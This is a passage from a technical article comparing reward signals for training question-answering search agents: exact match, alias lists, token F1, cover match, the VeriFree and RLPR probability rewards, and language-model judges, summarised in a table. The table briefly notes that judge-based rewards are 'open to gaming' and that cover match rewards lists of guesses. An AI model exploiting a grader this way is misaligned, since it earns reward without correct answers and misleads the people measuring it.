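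Qi and colleagues suggest that a competing multilingual agent may have scored poorly partly because it rarely earned EM rewards. They didn't train their own agent with a judge, so nobody knows how much better it might have done with one.

### Accepting more answers without a judge

#### Longer lists of accepted answers

Adding aliases and translations to the reference answers keeps EM free to run and predictable, and a person can inspect the accepted answers before training begins. For questions about people and places, much of the work could be automated, because public databases such as Wikidata store names in many languages.

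Adding ambiguous names can create false positives. "Congo", for example, could refer to either of two neighbouring countries. These errors are easy to correct once somebody notices them, and the model can't add its own entries to the list.

A thorough list of accepted answers could remove most of the false negatives that Kamalloo and colleagues traced to name variants and missing alternative answers. It would help less with answers phrased as descriptions, because nobody can list every way of saying "through advertisements". None of the training studies discussed here compares a short list with a long one.

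#### The probability of the reference answer

Two methods from 2025, VeriFree and RLPR, compute the reward without grading the model's answer. They let the model write its reasoning, insert the reference answer after it, and calculate how likely the model was to write that answer. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely earns a higher reward.

In VeriFree, the reward for reasoning $z$ on question $x$ is the probability $\pi(y^* \mid x, z)$ of the whole reference answer $y^*$. This is closely related to EM. If the model wrote many answers after the same reasoning, and EM compared the strings without any clean-up, the average EM score would be

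$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[\mathbf{1}(y = y^*)\big] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(y = y^*)$ is 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. VeriFree therefore gives the reward that EM would give on average, without the luck of which answer the model happens to write.

This can provide a training signal even when every answer in a group scores zero. Suppose three rollouts correctly conclude that the answer is Germany, but the model would then write "Deutschland" 90% of the time and "Germany" only 10%. Two other rollouts conclude that it is Argentina, and the probability of writing "Germany" falls to 0.1%. EM would probably give all five zero. GRPO's formula turns the probabilities of "Germany", 0.1 for the first three and 0.001 for the other two, into advantages of +0.82 and −1.22, the same values that a perfect grader would produce.

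The method can still undervalue a paraphrase. If the reference is "Germany", a rollout whose reasoning ends with "Germany" will usually make the reference more likely, and so get a higher reward, than one whose reasoning ends with "Deutschland", although both are right. VeriFree also has trouble with long references because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so one unexpected word can reduce the reward to almost zero.

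RLPR averages the token probabilities instead. If a reference has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, their product is 0.008 but their average is 0.60. A single unusual word therefore lowers the score less, though the average still favours the reference's wording. RLPR also subtracts the score the reference would get without any reasoning, so the model gets less reward for answers it could have guessed. Both methods were designed for reasoning questions. A search agent would complicate them, because the passages it retrieves may contain the reference word for word.

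### How the options compare

In all three comparisons with search agents, a language model graded the final test. Wan and colleagues checked 100 verdicts by hand and Jiang and colleagues checked 1,000, but neither team reports human grades separately for each training reward. Some of the gains in the table could therefore come from answers that a language model accepts but a person would reject.

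| Reward | Correct answers it misses | Wrong answers it rewards | Cost | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM, one reference | Any other wording or language | Very few | Almost none | Works if the agent can learn the wording; no benefit in s3 |
| EM, many references | Forms missing from the list | Few, mostly from ambiguous names | Building the list | No direct comparison |
| Token F1 | Answers that share no word with the reference | Near misses, with partial credit | Almost none | Mixed results against EM; worse than a judge for Wan and colleagues |
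| Cover match | Translations and synonyms | Lists of guesses, negations | Almost none | 6.6 points above EM in s3 |
| Probability of the reference | Gives other wordings too little credit | Some credit for easily guessed answers | One more calculation per rollout | Designed for reasoning without search |
| String check, then judge | Few | Whatever the judge wrongly accepts; open to gaming | 25.7% more training time for Huang and colleagues | 8.4 points above EM in s3; 2.3 above rules in maths |
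| Judge for every answer | Few | The judge's errors; open to gaming | One judgement per answer | 3.8 points above EM for Wu and colleagues; 9.1 in s3 |
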